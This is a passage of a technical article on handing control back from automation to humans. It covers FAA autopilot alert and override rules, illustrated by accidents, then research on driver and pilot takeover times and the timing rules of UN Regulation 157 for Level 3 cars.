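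The rule still leaves a lot to judgement, because it sets no maximum bank angle or acceleration for either grade. The FAA acknowledged that there is not always a clearly correct answer, and gave the example of an acceleration that is a significant transient in a small commuter aircraft but not necessarily in a jumbo jet. A single numerical limit would be easier to check but might be too strict for some aircraft and too lenient for others.

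### The disengagement warning

Under paragraph (j), each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning after the autopilot disengages. The warning must be timely and distinct from every other cockpit warning. Autothrust disengagement requires only a caution, a lower level of alert, because the crew doesn't normally have to change the thrust immediately.

The European rule already required an autopilot warning. The earlier US rule did not, but American manufacturers provided one to comply with a general requirement to alert crews to unsafe conditions.

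The warning is required even if a pilot disengages the autopilot on purpose, since the other pilot may not know. In its circular, the FAA says the sound should last long enough for both pilots to recognise it, but not so long that it interferes with their communication. It should continue until a pilot presses the quick disengagement button on the control wheel, re-engages the autopilot or silences the warning in another acceptable way. Under the 2001 policy, a pilot who had used the button to disengage the autopilot would have to press it again to cancel the sound.

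On aircraft with several autopilots working together, losing one does not always require this warning. The FAA recommends a caution if the crew needs to know immediately and may have to act, and a lower-level advisory if the crew only needs to know.

The disengagement warning can't give a pilot time to prepare, because it comes after the autopilot has disengaged. In the earlier example, an aircraft rolling at 12 degrees per second would bank 24 degrees during a 2-second delay. If an aircraft is badly out of trim, the pilot needs an alert while the autopilot is still engaged.

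### Bark before bite

The FAA calls such an alert "bark before bite". Paragraph 45.d of its circular describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally up to the limit of its authority for an extended period while the crew was unaware of the danger. It recommends an alert, normally a caution or a warning, for conditions in which flying by hand after disengagement could require exceptional skill or alertness. The manufacturer should consider three situations:

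- The autopilot is holding a sustained roll command, for example against uneven ice, fuel or thrust.
- It is holding a sustained pitch command, for example because the automatic trim does not work.
- The aircraft's pitch or bank exceeds the angles the autopilot is designed to command.

The third alert closely matches a warning that the NTSB recommended in 1998. On Comair 3272, it would have sounded before the bank reached 45 degrees.

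The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. If the manufacturer designs it to disengage when the aircraft is too far out of trim, it must alert the crew early enough for them to recognise the problem and disengage it themselves. In the procedure the FAA describes, the pilot grips the controls firmly, disengages the autopilot and retrims as necessary. The disturbance still occurs, but the pilot expects it and can counter it immediately.

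When the FAA proposed an earlier version of this guidance in 1999, one objection from manufacturers and other commenters was that keeping an autopilot engaged after a failure could make the effects worse. The FAA agreed that some failures, such as a fault in the autopilot's processor or a failed servo, require immediate disengagement with no earlier alert. It limited the guidance to conditions that last or build up over time, and to those that would not by themselves disengage the autopilot.

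Another commenter said that existing autopilots were safe and that alerts might make crews less watchful. The FAA replied that the alert would support a watchful crew, not replace one, and that pilots sometimes miss even obvious signs of trouble. The accidents support the FAA's second point, but they don't show whether relying on the alert would make crews less watchful.

The alert also affects how manufacturers test the design. Without one, the test pilot has to keep hands off the controls after the autopilot disengages until the assumed recognition and reaction times have passed. The FAA's 2004 proposal allowed the pilot to respond without those delays if there was an alert. In the example with 80% of authority in use, removing the delays would avoid 4 seconds of uncontrolled roll, or up to 48 degrees of bank.

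An aircraft could therefore pass with a disturbance that would be unacceptable without the alert. This allowance is reasonable only if crews notice the alert and prepare. A crew that misses it, or mistakes it for a nuisance alert, faces the full disturbance unprepared.

### Choosing when the alert should sound

The FAA gives no percentage of authority at which the alert should sound. If the autopilot's command grows steadily from zero to full authority in a time T, an alert at a fraction f of full authority leaves:

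time left = (1 − f) × T

The table compares slow and fast growth. The last column shows how fast the aircraft would roll if the pilot disengaged the autopilot as soon as the alert sounded, again assuming that full authority equals 15 degrees per second:

| Time to full authority | Alert at | Time left | Roll rate on disengaging at the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 5 minutes | 7.5° per second |
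| 10 minutes | 90% | 1 minute | 13.5° per second |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 30 seconds | 7.5° per second |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 6 seconds | 13.5° per second |

If the pilot takes 4 seconds to react, an alert 6 seconds before the limit leaves only 2 seconds to address the cause. An alert at 50% gives more time and makes the disturbance smaller if the pilot disengages promptly.

On Flight 006, half of the autopilot's authority was about 11.5 degrees of control wheel. The wheel passed that angle between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, so an alert at 50% of authority would have sounded 33 to 63 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. An alert at 90% would have sounded less than 33 seconds before the limit. Even the later alert would have given the crew more than a minute before the bank reached 64 degrees, which might have been enough time to apply rudder.

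A lower threshold causes more nuisance alerts, because an autopilot may need half its authority in ordinary conditions, such as a moderate fuel imbalance combined with turbulence. Suppose harmless conditions trigger an alert once every 50 flight hours at the 50% threshold and once every 5,000 hours at 90%. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get 16 nuisance alerts a year with the lower threshold and about one every six years with the higher one.

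The manufacturer could instead base the alert on the predicted time until the autopilot reaches its limit. An alert set for 30 seconds before the limit would sound at 50% of authority if the command takes 60 seconds to reach the limit, but at 95% if it takes 10 minutes. In the slow case, the crew would have enough time but would take over an aircraft almost fully out of trim. A second alert at a fixed percentage would solve that problem but would cause more nuisance alerts.

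The crew also needs to know what to do. On flight 006, the correct response was to trim the rudder before disengaging the autopilot. In ice, the crew may need to increase speed and fly out of it. The FAA lets the manufacturer choose the number and type of alerts, based on the conditions detected and the procedures for dealing with them.

### Fighting the autopilot at Nagoya

A pilot can also put an aircraft badly out of trim by pushing or pulling against an engaged autopilot. An airliner's pitch depends on both the elevator, which the control column moves, and the horizontal stabiliser in front of it, which the trim system slowly tilts. If the pilot pushes the column forward while the autopilot is commanding a climb, the elevator pushes the nose down and the automatic trim may tilt the stabiliser to bring it up. Because the two surfaces then oppose each other, the aircraft may seem fairly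 steady until the pilot lets go or the autopilot disengages.

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994 when the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which followed that mode. The first officer kept pushing the column forward to continue the approach. In about 20 seconds, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12.

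On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disengage the autopilot in go-around mode. Airbus had offered a modification in 1993 that would have made it do so, but the airline had not yet installed it. When the crew eventually disengaged the autopilot, the stabiliser was still far nose-up. As the aircraft slowed, automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hung below the wings. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

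The stall protection worked as intended, but the thrust it added made the out-of-trim aircraft harder to control. The FAA also noted that the crew had retracted the flaps too far. An earlier disengagement could have kept the stabiliser from moving so far, but the crew also had to understand why the aircraft was trying to climb.

A pilot can cause an upset even when taking over intentionally, as happened in a less serious case on 13 July 1996. An American Airlines MD-11 was descending to 24,000 feet on autopilot near Westerly, Rhode Island. Worried that it might not level off in time, the captain began pulling on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g and then oscillated, injuring four people.

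### Making an override safe

Paragraph (l) of the rule prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the controls. The FAA chose the word "potential" because an aircraft can appear under control during an override and become dangerous only when something else happens, such as the pilot suddenly releasing the column. Paragraph (l) covers the condition that builds up while the autopilot is engaged, and paragraph (d) limits the transient when the autopilot disengages.

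In one of the two designs the circular accepts, the autopilot disengages when the pilot applies a significant force. A light bump from a pilot getting into the seat should not disengage it. On some aircraft, the FAA found 25 pounds at the column or wheel suitable for phases of flight other than the approach. It has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disengagements close to the ground.

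A force just below the disengagement threshold can still be dangerous if it lasts. Suppose a pilot pushes with 20 pounds for 10 seconds against an autopilot that disengages at 25. If the automatic trim opposed the pilot at about the rate seen at Nagoya, it would move the stabiliser 3 or 4 degrees without the autopilot disengaging. The FAA therefore says that the trim should not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion at disengagement.

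In the other design, the autopilot stays engaged however much force the pilot applies, but the override must remain safe even if the pilot pushes for a long time and then lets go abruptly. The manufacturer may use an alert and a crew procedure to help meet this requirement. Stopping the trim while the pilot is pushing addresses the cause more directly, but it requires the system to detect the force. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association estimated that adding force sensors would cost about $200,000 to develop for the first application and $12,000 per aircraft. It estimated that an out-of-trim alert would cost $120,000 to develop for the first application, with minimal extra cost per aircraft.

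The manufacturer Dassault disagreed with the FAA's decision to treat an override as a normal event. It supported reasonable protection but stressed that the pilot was responsible for using the system properly. A member of the working group had also worried that the wording would make an override seem like a normal way to disengage an autopilot.

The FAA replied that pilots do not always disengage the autopilot first, regardless of their training. They may need to avoid another aircraft immediately, or may push the controls to "assist" an autopilot that seems too slow. Because the FAA classed an override as a normal event, the rule allows only a minor transient afterward. If the FAA had classed it as non-normal, the rule would have allowed a significant transient, possibly with injuries. The FAA did not ban overrides, because a pilot may need one to regain control if the autopilot fails to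 disengage.

Paragraph (m) extends the same protection to the thrust levers. The crew must be able to move them without excessive force while the autothrust is engaged, and the autothrust's response must not create a potential hazard. Under the circular, the autothrust may disengage with an alert, or stay engaged if that is safe. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 showed the danger of an autothrottle that stays engaged and moves the levers back.

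## How long people take to resume control

Aircraft certification assumes that a pilot needs a few seconds to recognise a problem and react. In studies, mostly of drivers in simulators, people have taken from under a second to more than three minutes to resume control. The measured time depends largely on what the person was doing beforehand, how urgent the situation is and which moment the researchers treat as the end of the takeover.

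### The stages of a takeover

A driver who has been reading has a lot to do after a transition demand:

1. Notice the sound, light or vibration.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Put hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals.
4. Understand the situation, including the traffic behind and the reason for the demand.
5. Decide whether to brake, steer or simply carry on.
6. Act, and bring the car under stable control.

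These stages overlap, and a driver can grip the wheel before understanding anything about the traffic. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 people on public roads, each of whom received four requests. In 72% of cases, the driver looked at the instrument cluster before taking hold of the wheel, putting a foot on the accelerator and switching the automation off. The order and timing varied between drivers.

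Takeover time covers only part of the process of resuming control. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), the international standard ISO 21959 ends takeover time when manual driving starts. The review itself ends it at the driver's first conscious input. Under both definitions, the measurement ends before the driver has stable control, and possibly before the driver has understood the situation.

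### Five or seven seconds' notice

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how much warning a distracted driver needs. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. Then the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, just as a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before reaching the crash, and the other half had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually, without a warning tone.

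To exclude accidental touches, the researchers counted an input only if the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way:

| | 5 seconds' notice | 7 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration of manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

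Drivers given 7 seconds instead of 5 used about one of the extra seconds before braking, which left the other, or about 33 metres at this speed, for the manoeuvre. The extra time helped, but these drivers were still less smooth than people who had been driving all along, with peak accelerations about three times as high. The difference in peak acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant.

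After exclusions, the researchers analysed only 28 drivers who had used the automation and 13 who had driven manually. All were employees of a car company, and most were young. The experiment is good evidence that 5 seconds was too short for some drivers, since three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, but it does not establish that 7 seconds is enough for the public.

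### Takeovers without time pressure

Many handbacks will happen for ordinary reasons, such as an approaching motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) therefore tested handbacks that were not emergencies. They had 26 people drive at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, once while watching the system and once while reading. A voice asked them to resume control, and the researchers told them to do so only when they felt it was safe.

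Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the results in full:

| | Watching the system | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Median | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| Slowest | 25.8 s | 21.0 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time, and the drivers probably spent part of that putting the magazine down. The slowest driver to take over was not reading.

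The drivers may have been able to act sooner than these long times suggest. They faced no imminent collision, and some may have waited for a gap in the traffic or a straighter piece of road. But a real driver who receives a non-urgent request on a quiet road may also wait, without knowing how much time is left to take over.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when they have more notice. The thesis describes a 2016 experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers took 4.3 seconds on average when they had 2 seconds' notice, and between 6.8 and 8.7 seconds when they had 30. Takeover times measured with generous notice therefore partly reflect how quickly drivers choose to act, while those measured in an emergency are closer to the fastest people can manage. The 4.3-second average also shows that people can miss an urgent deadline.

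### What 129 studies have in common

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

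To separate the causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that the simulator, the instructions and the participants were as similar as possible:

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available instead of shorter | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
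| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone slows a driver far more than looking at a fixed screen, which suggests that much of the delay comes from having to put the phone down. A manufacturer can therefore offer films and games on the car's own display, and can also add a sound to every request to take control. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

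Of the factors with good evidence, the time available had the largest effect on how long people took to resume control. The 2.72-second average is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how many researchers chose to stage emergencies. More than half of the 520 averages came from highly urgent situations, typically with no more than 8 seconds before a collision.

### Why an average is the wrong figure for design

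A car that allows exactly the median takeover time gives half its drivers too little time. The slowest drivers' reaction times are also much further from the median than the fastest drivers'. In the studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the mean and median, the mean was about 12% higher because a few slow responses pull it up.

The reading condition in Eriksson's thesis can be used to estimate how much time a design would need. The median was 6.06 seconds, and the middle half of the times covered a span of 2.39 seconds. A log-normal curve, a skewed curve that often suits reaction times, gives these results when fitted to those two figures:

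| Time allowed | Takeovers that would be late |
|---|---|
| 6.1 s | 50% |
| 8 s | 17% |
| 10 s | 4% |
| 12 s | 1% |

Even the last row may be too optimistic. The curve implies that only about one takeover in 100,000 would last 21 seconds, but one of the roughly 300 in the experiment did. A curve that fits typical drivers well can badly underestimate how long slow drivers take. If 100,000 cars each issued one demand a week, even a 1% rate of late handbacks would mean 1,000 every week.

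If a fixed margin added to the average takeover time is adequate for attentive drivers, it will be too small for drivers holding a phone. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow drivers on average also tend to make their times vary more. The thesis recommends that cars detect when the driver is looking away and allow a few more seconds for the takeover.

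Engineers use the average time drivers take to resume control as a threshold. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2.72 seconds, the average of many experiments, as generally considered the minimum that a driver needs to regain control safely. However, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means in their analysis.

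The cars in those tests fell far short of even that lenient standard. When they could no longer keep to the lane, one car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving it, and another 0.47 seconds before. Only a driver who was already watching the road and had noticed the problem could have kept the car in its lane.

### Fast reactions and poor control

In Gold's experiment, the drivers with less notice reacted faster but drove worse. They braked more often, and fewer of them checked their mirrors. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Nobody hit anything because the researchers had left the next lane empty, but on a real motorway some of the drivers with the shortest takeover times could have steered into another car about 2 seconds after the request.

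A driver can put their hands on the wheel within a second or two of a tone because that requires no knowledge of the traffic. Checking the next lane takes longer, and a driver who believes there is no time may skip it. Braking hard is reasonable when the driver doesn't know whether the next lane is clear, since it gains time, but it endangers anyone following closely. Peak accelerations in the 5-second group were also about 0.7 g, which might not be possible on a wet or icy road.

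Drivers who take over slowly can still drive well. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automation Aftereffects* that takeover time has not reliably predicted how well people drive afterwards. A driver who takes 6 seconds to switch off the automation may have spent 4 of them studying the road. The delay matters when it uses up time the driver needs to avoid a hazard.

Researchers therefore also measure what happens after the takeover, such as the strongest braking, the smallest gap to an obstacle and how steadily the car keeps its lane. These measures depend on the hazard, so a driver who changes lanes carelessly can still score well if the next lane is empty. The meta-analysis did not cover takeover quality, so readers cannot tell from its figure of 2.72 seconds how many of the takeovers would have ended safely.

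### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Automation can make drivers sleepy even when they are supposed to supervise it. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared automated and manual drives by people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. During and after the automated drive, they felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention, and they fell asleep involuntarily more often. A 2025 review, *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, concluded that research had not yet revealed the mechanism by which drowsiness affects takeovers.

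A future Level 4 car might let its driver sleep. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, measured how long people take to wake up and start driving when they are not rushed. Nine people made 33 drives in a simulator. After a nap, they took 1.5 minutes on average, and the longest takeover lasted about 3.5 minutes. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 3 kilometres in 1.5 minutes and about 7.6 kilometres in 3.5. A car can plan for a motorway exit that far ahead, but its sensors cannot detect a broken-down lorry from anywhere near that distance.

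How quickly a person can resume control depends more on whether they have been asleep than on whether their eyes were shut. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, the same research institute's work suggests that someone resting with closed eyes is ready to take over after about 10 seconds, while someone who has slept needs at least two minutes.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 people who had slept only about four hours the night before. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a simulator before an alarm signalled that they had to take over within 30 seconds. Electrodes on the scalp recorded how deeply they slept.

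People who woke from deeper stages of sleep made more driving errors, but the length of the nap made little difference. Takeover times rose clearly only after the lightest stage, and the increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. Takeover time alone would therefore not have identified the group that drove worst. After deeper sleep, the drivers' hearts beat faster while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep. The researchers suspect that the stress of having to act raised the heart rate, so a driver may feel shaken awake and still think slowly.

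Aviation has dealt with grogginess after sleep for longer than the car industry has. Guidelines cited by Tomzig and colleagues recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators identified this grogginess as the main cause.

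### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator, researchers can stage the same crash for every driver without hurting anyone. But the drivers know they cannot be hurt, and in many simulators they do not feel the car brake or turn.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the unhurried takeovers with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds on the road, compared with 4.6 in the simulator, and the slowest was 15.4 seconds, compared with 25.8. Real danger may have made people act sooner, but the road drivers had also taken extra driver training and had a safety driver beside them. The road drivers could switch the automation off with the brake or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The researchers thought the driving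 environment explained most of the difference, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

They also reported a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times and took it as strong support for simulators. However, they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before calculating it, and two sorted lists of reaction times will nearly always correlate strongly. The figure therefore shows that the distributions have similar shapes. It does not show that a person who is slow in a simulator is slow on the road. The results support using simulators to compare designs, for example with and without a sound, more than using them to set how many seconds a car must allow.

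In the 2023 road study by Pipkorn and colleagues, all 30 drivers switched the automation off within 10 seconds of every request. This is encouraging, but there were only 120 requests, four per driver. Even if the requests were independent, the true rate of takeovers longer than 10 seconds could plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. Requests to the same driver are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The drivers had also used the automation for only 5 or 6 minutes at a time, and were already looking at the road for 38% of the requests.

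The earlier test-track experiment lasted longer and added a hazard. Seventeen Volvo employees rode behind another car at up to 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat acted as the automation. After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, they received a request to take over. Five to seven seconds later, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a narrow path between traffic cones. Nobody crashed, and the drivers began steering at least as early as they had when driving manually. They drove slightly faster and with slightly stronger accelerations after automation, but the effects were smaller than in simulators.

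These results could mean that simulators exaggerate the problem, but they could also reflect differences in timing and speed. Gold's drivers received the request when the hazard appeared, whereas the Volvo drivers had normally taken over before they could see the cones and were driving at little more than half the speed. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the real car or the earlier request made the difference. If it was the request, the finding is useful to designers but provides little evidence about simulators. It also provides no evidence about automated drives of an hour or more, when a Level 3 system would be most attractive.

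Professional drivers can take over much faster. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to do so in 272 disengagements on public roads. They were trained and paid to watch for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a distracted customer would take over.

### Surprise and startle in pilots

Pilots are trained to take over and practise emergencies regularly, but in most exercises they know roughly what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested how well pilots respond when they do not expect the emergency. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator and dealt with stalls, windshear and engine failures on take-off. They responded correctly and in much the same way when the events came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were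 less appropriate and varied widely between pilots when the events came unexpectedly.

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, and either may be involved when a person has to resume control. Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is the reaction to an event that contradicts what a person expects, and it can last much longer because the person has to work out a new explanation. A silent failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

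Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had twenty pilots practise recovering from a stall in a simulator and then face one stall they expected and one they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them, although they had practised those steps shortly before. Besides knowing the procedure, they had to recognise that it was time to use it, which the crew of Air France flight 447 apparently never did.

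Both experiments probably understate the effect, because pilots in a simulator study expect something to go wrong, unlike pilots eight hours into a routine flight.

### How manual skill fades

Some hand-flying skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control movements were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising an instrument failure.

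Pilots can also lose fine control. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer take-offs and landings, generally flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice seemed to matter more than how long ago a pilot had trained. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can lose some precision and still fly acceptably. Losing mental skills is probably more serious in a handback, because the pilot needs them to understand why the automation has disengaged.

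### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem is hard to avoid. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are usually the routine ones. They leave the rest to the person, who mainly has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* dealt mainly with industrial plants, but researchers on aircraft and cars still cite it.

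People are poorly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. Few can watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of the situation, which people normally build up by controlling the process themselves. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When the automation disengages, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than average despite being out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

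One remedy is to keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. This should preserve manual control skills, but it does less for the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weaker, because a pilot who hand-flies in good weather with every display working does not have to diagnose anything.

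Simulator training can cover rare failures, but only those that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge also made this objection, and recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found some support for that approach. Two groups of 10 pilots practised the same kinds of control problem. One group knew what to expect, and the other met the problems in an unpredictable and varied order. The second group later did better on a new problem that surprised both groups. The sample was small, and the test came too soon after training to show how long the benefit lasts.

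Drivers have no equivalent of a pilot's recurrent training. In experiments, their second takeover was a second faster than their first, but it usually came within the same session. If a Level 3 car unexpectedly needed its driver to take over once every 10,000 km, someone who drove 15,000 km a year with the system on would face one unplanned takeover every eight months. If the system needed the driver a tenth as often, the gap would be nearly seven years.

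## Timing the handback to a driver

A driver who has been reading may need ten seconds or more to take over, but a car's sensors may detect a problem only about four seconds before the car reaches it. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a Level 3 system to keep driving after it issues a transition demand, until the driver takes over or the car begins to stop by itself. Paragraph 5.4 sets out this procedure, and paragraph 6.1 sets out the checks on the driver. The figures below come from the amendments in force since January 2023. According to the Council of the EU, the World Forum might amend the regulation in June 2026, so later versions may differ in detail.

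### What triggers a transition demand

| Trigger | When the car must issue the demand |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event if nobody takes over |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks | On detecting it |
| Failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detecting it |
| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or seat belt unbuckled | On detecting it |
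| Driver apparently unable to respond | After no more than 15 seconds of warning |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or signals a turn firmly enough to rule out an accident | Immediately for the pedals; the regulation gives no time for the indicator |

Only the rule on planned events guarantees a distance. For an unplanned event or a failure, how much notice the driver gets depends on how early the car detects the problem.

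### From the demand to the takeover

When the demand begins, the car must show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both. It must also shut off any film or game on its built-in screens. The rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, although holding a device delayed takeovers in experiments far more than looking at a fixed screen did.

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it should stop only if the situation requires it, such as for a queue ahead. It must operate the wipers, lights and demisters that the driver will need. If the system can change lanes, it should not start a lane change that a planned takeover demand would interrupt, because the driver might then take over between lanes.

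The car must escalate its demand within 4 seconds of first telling the driver to take over. Unless the car is stationary, the escalated demand must include a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a brief jolt of the brakes. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began.

An unresponsive driver gets at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop. In the curve fitted to Eriksson's reading drivers in the previous section, about 4% of takeovers took longer than that. The car would still be under automatic control while it slowed for those drivers. Stopping from 130 km/h takes another 9 seconds at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, and the driver can take over at any point during it. The slowest reader in the experiment needed 21 seconds, by which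 time the car would already have stopped on the motorway.

After a severe failure, however, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows that the system may no longer meet its other requirements, but it must still aim for a safe transfer of control. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way. The regulation's examples of severe vehicle failures include a loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A driver could therefore get the least notice when the car is hardest to drive, much like a pilot whose autopilot disengages in heavy icing.

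### How the system releases control

In many cars, touching the brake switches off cruise control. A Level 3 system also steers, and a driver who brakes may not be holding the wheel. Under the regulation, braking or accelerating therefore ends the automation only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise the pedal input starts a transition demand, and the system continues to steer. The off switch has to resist accidental presses, and when the driver uses it, the car must ensure that they have control of the steering.

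During a demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. This partly addresses a problem found in Gold's experiment, where drivers with little notice acted before looking around. But a camera can confirm only where drivers are looking, so a driver could pass the check without having understood that a lorry is approaching in the next lane.

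After the release, the car must not drop into a lower level of automation that continues to steer or control the speed. It may fade out its steering support gradually so the driver can get used to the wheel, and emergency functions such as automatic braking stay on. This rule prevents a driver from taking over the steering while wrong about whether the car is still doing part of the work.

### Checking that the driver can respond

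A sleeping driver cannot respond to a transition demand, so the system must look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of sign have each confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, the system must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car issues a transition demand.

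Suppose that a driver falls asleep just after the system has confirmed both signs, and that the manufacturer uses the full time allowed at every step:

30 s + 15 s + 10 s = 55 s

At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 km in the 55 seconds before it began to stop. A good system should begin stopping sooner, because it may judge the driver unavailable at any time, and a camera can detect closed eyes well before 30 seconds have passed. The car keeps steering and braking for obstacles throughout, but a severe failure might happen while nobody is ready to take over.

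Availability is a deliberately low standard. A driver absorbed in a film blinks and moves normally, so the system counts them as available, although they may know nothing about the traffic. The stricter check on where the driver is looking applies only when the system is about to release control.

### How far ahead the demand has to come

For a planned event, the car needs room for both the demand and the stop. If it travels at speed v for a time T and then brakes at a constant deceleration a, the distance is:

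d = vT + v² ÷ (2a)

The table uses the minimum of 10 seconds and braking at 4 m/s². The last two columns show the detection range that the regulation requires at each maximum speed, and how long the car would take to cover it without slowing down:

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance | Total | Required detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
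| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m | 2.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

A car travelling at 130 km/h must therefore issue the takeover demand at least 524 metres before its exit. A map can easily provide this much notice, but the required sensor range is less than a third of that distance.

The total changes considerably with the design. Allowing 15 seconds instead of 10 would raise it to about 705 metres, and braking at a gentler 2 m/s² would raise it to 687 metres. If the car slowed by 1 m/s² throughout the demand, it would reach 94 km/h after 10 seconds and need only about 396 metres in all. Slowing early also makes the car easier to take over, though it may surprise drivers behind.

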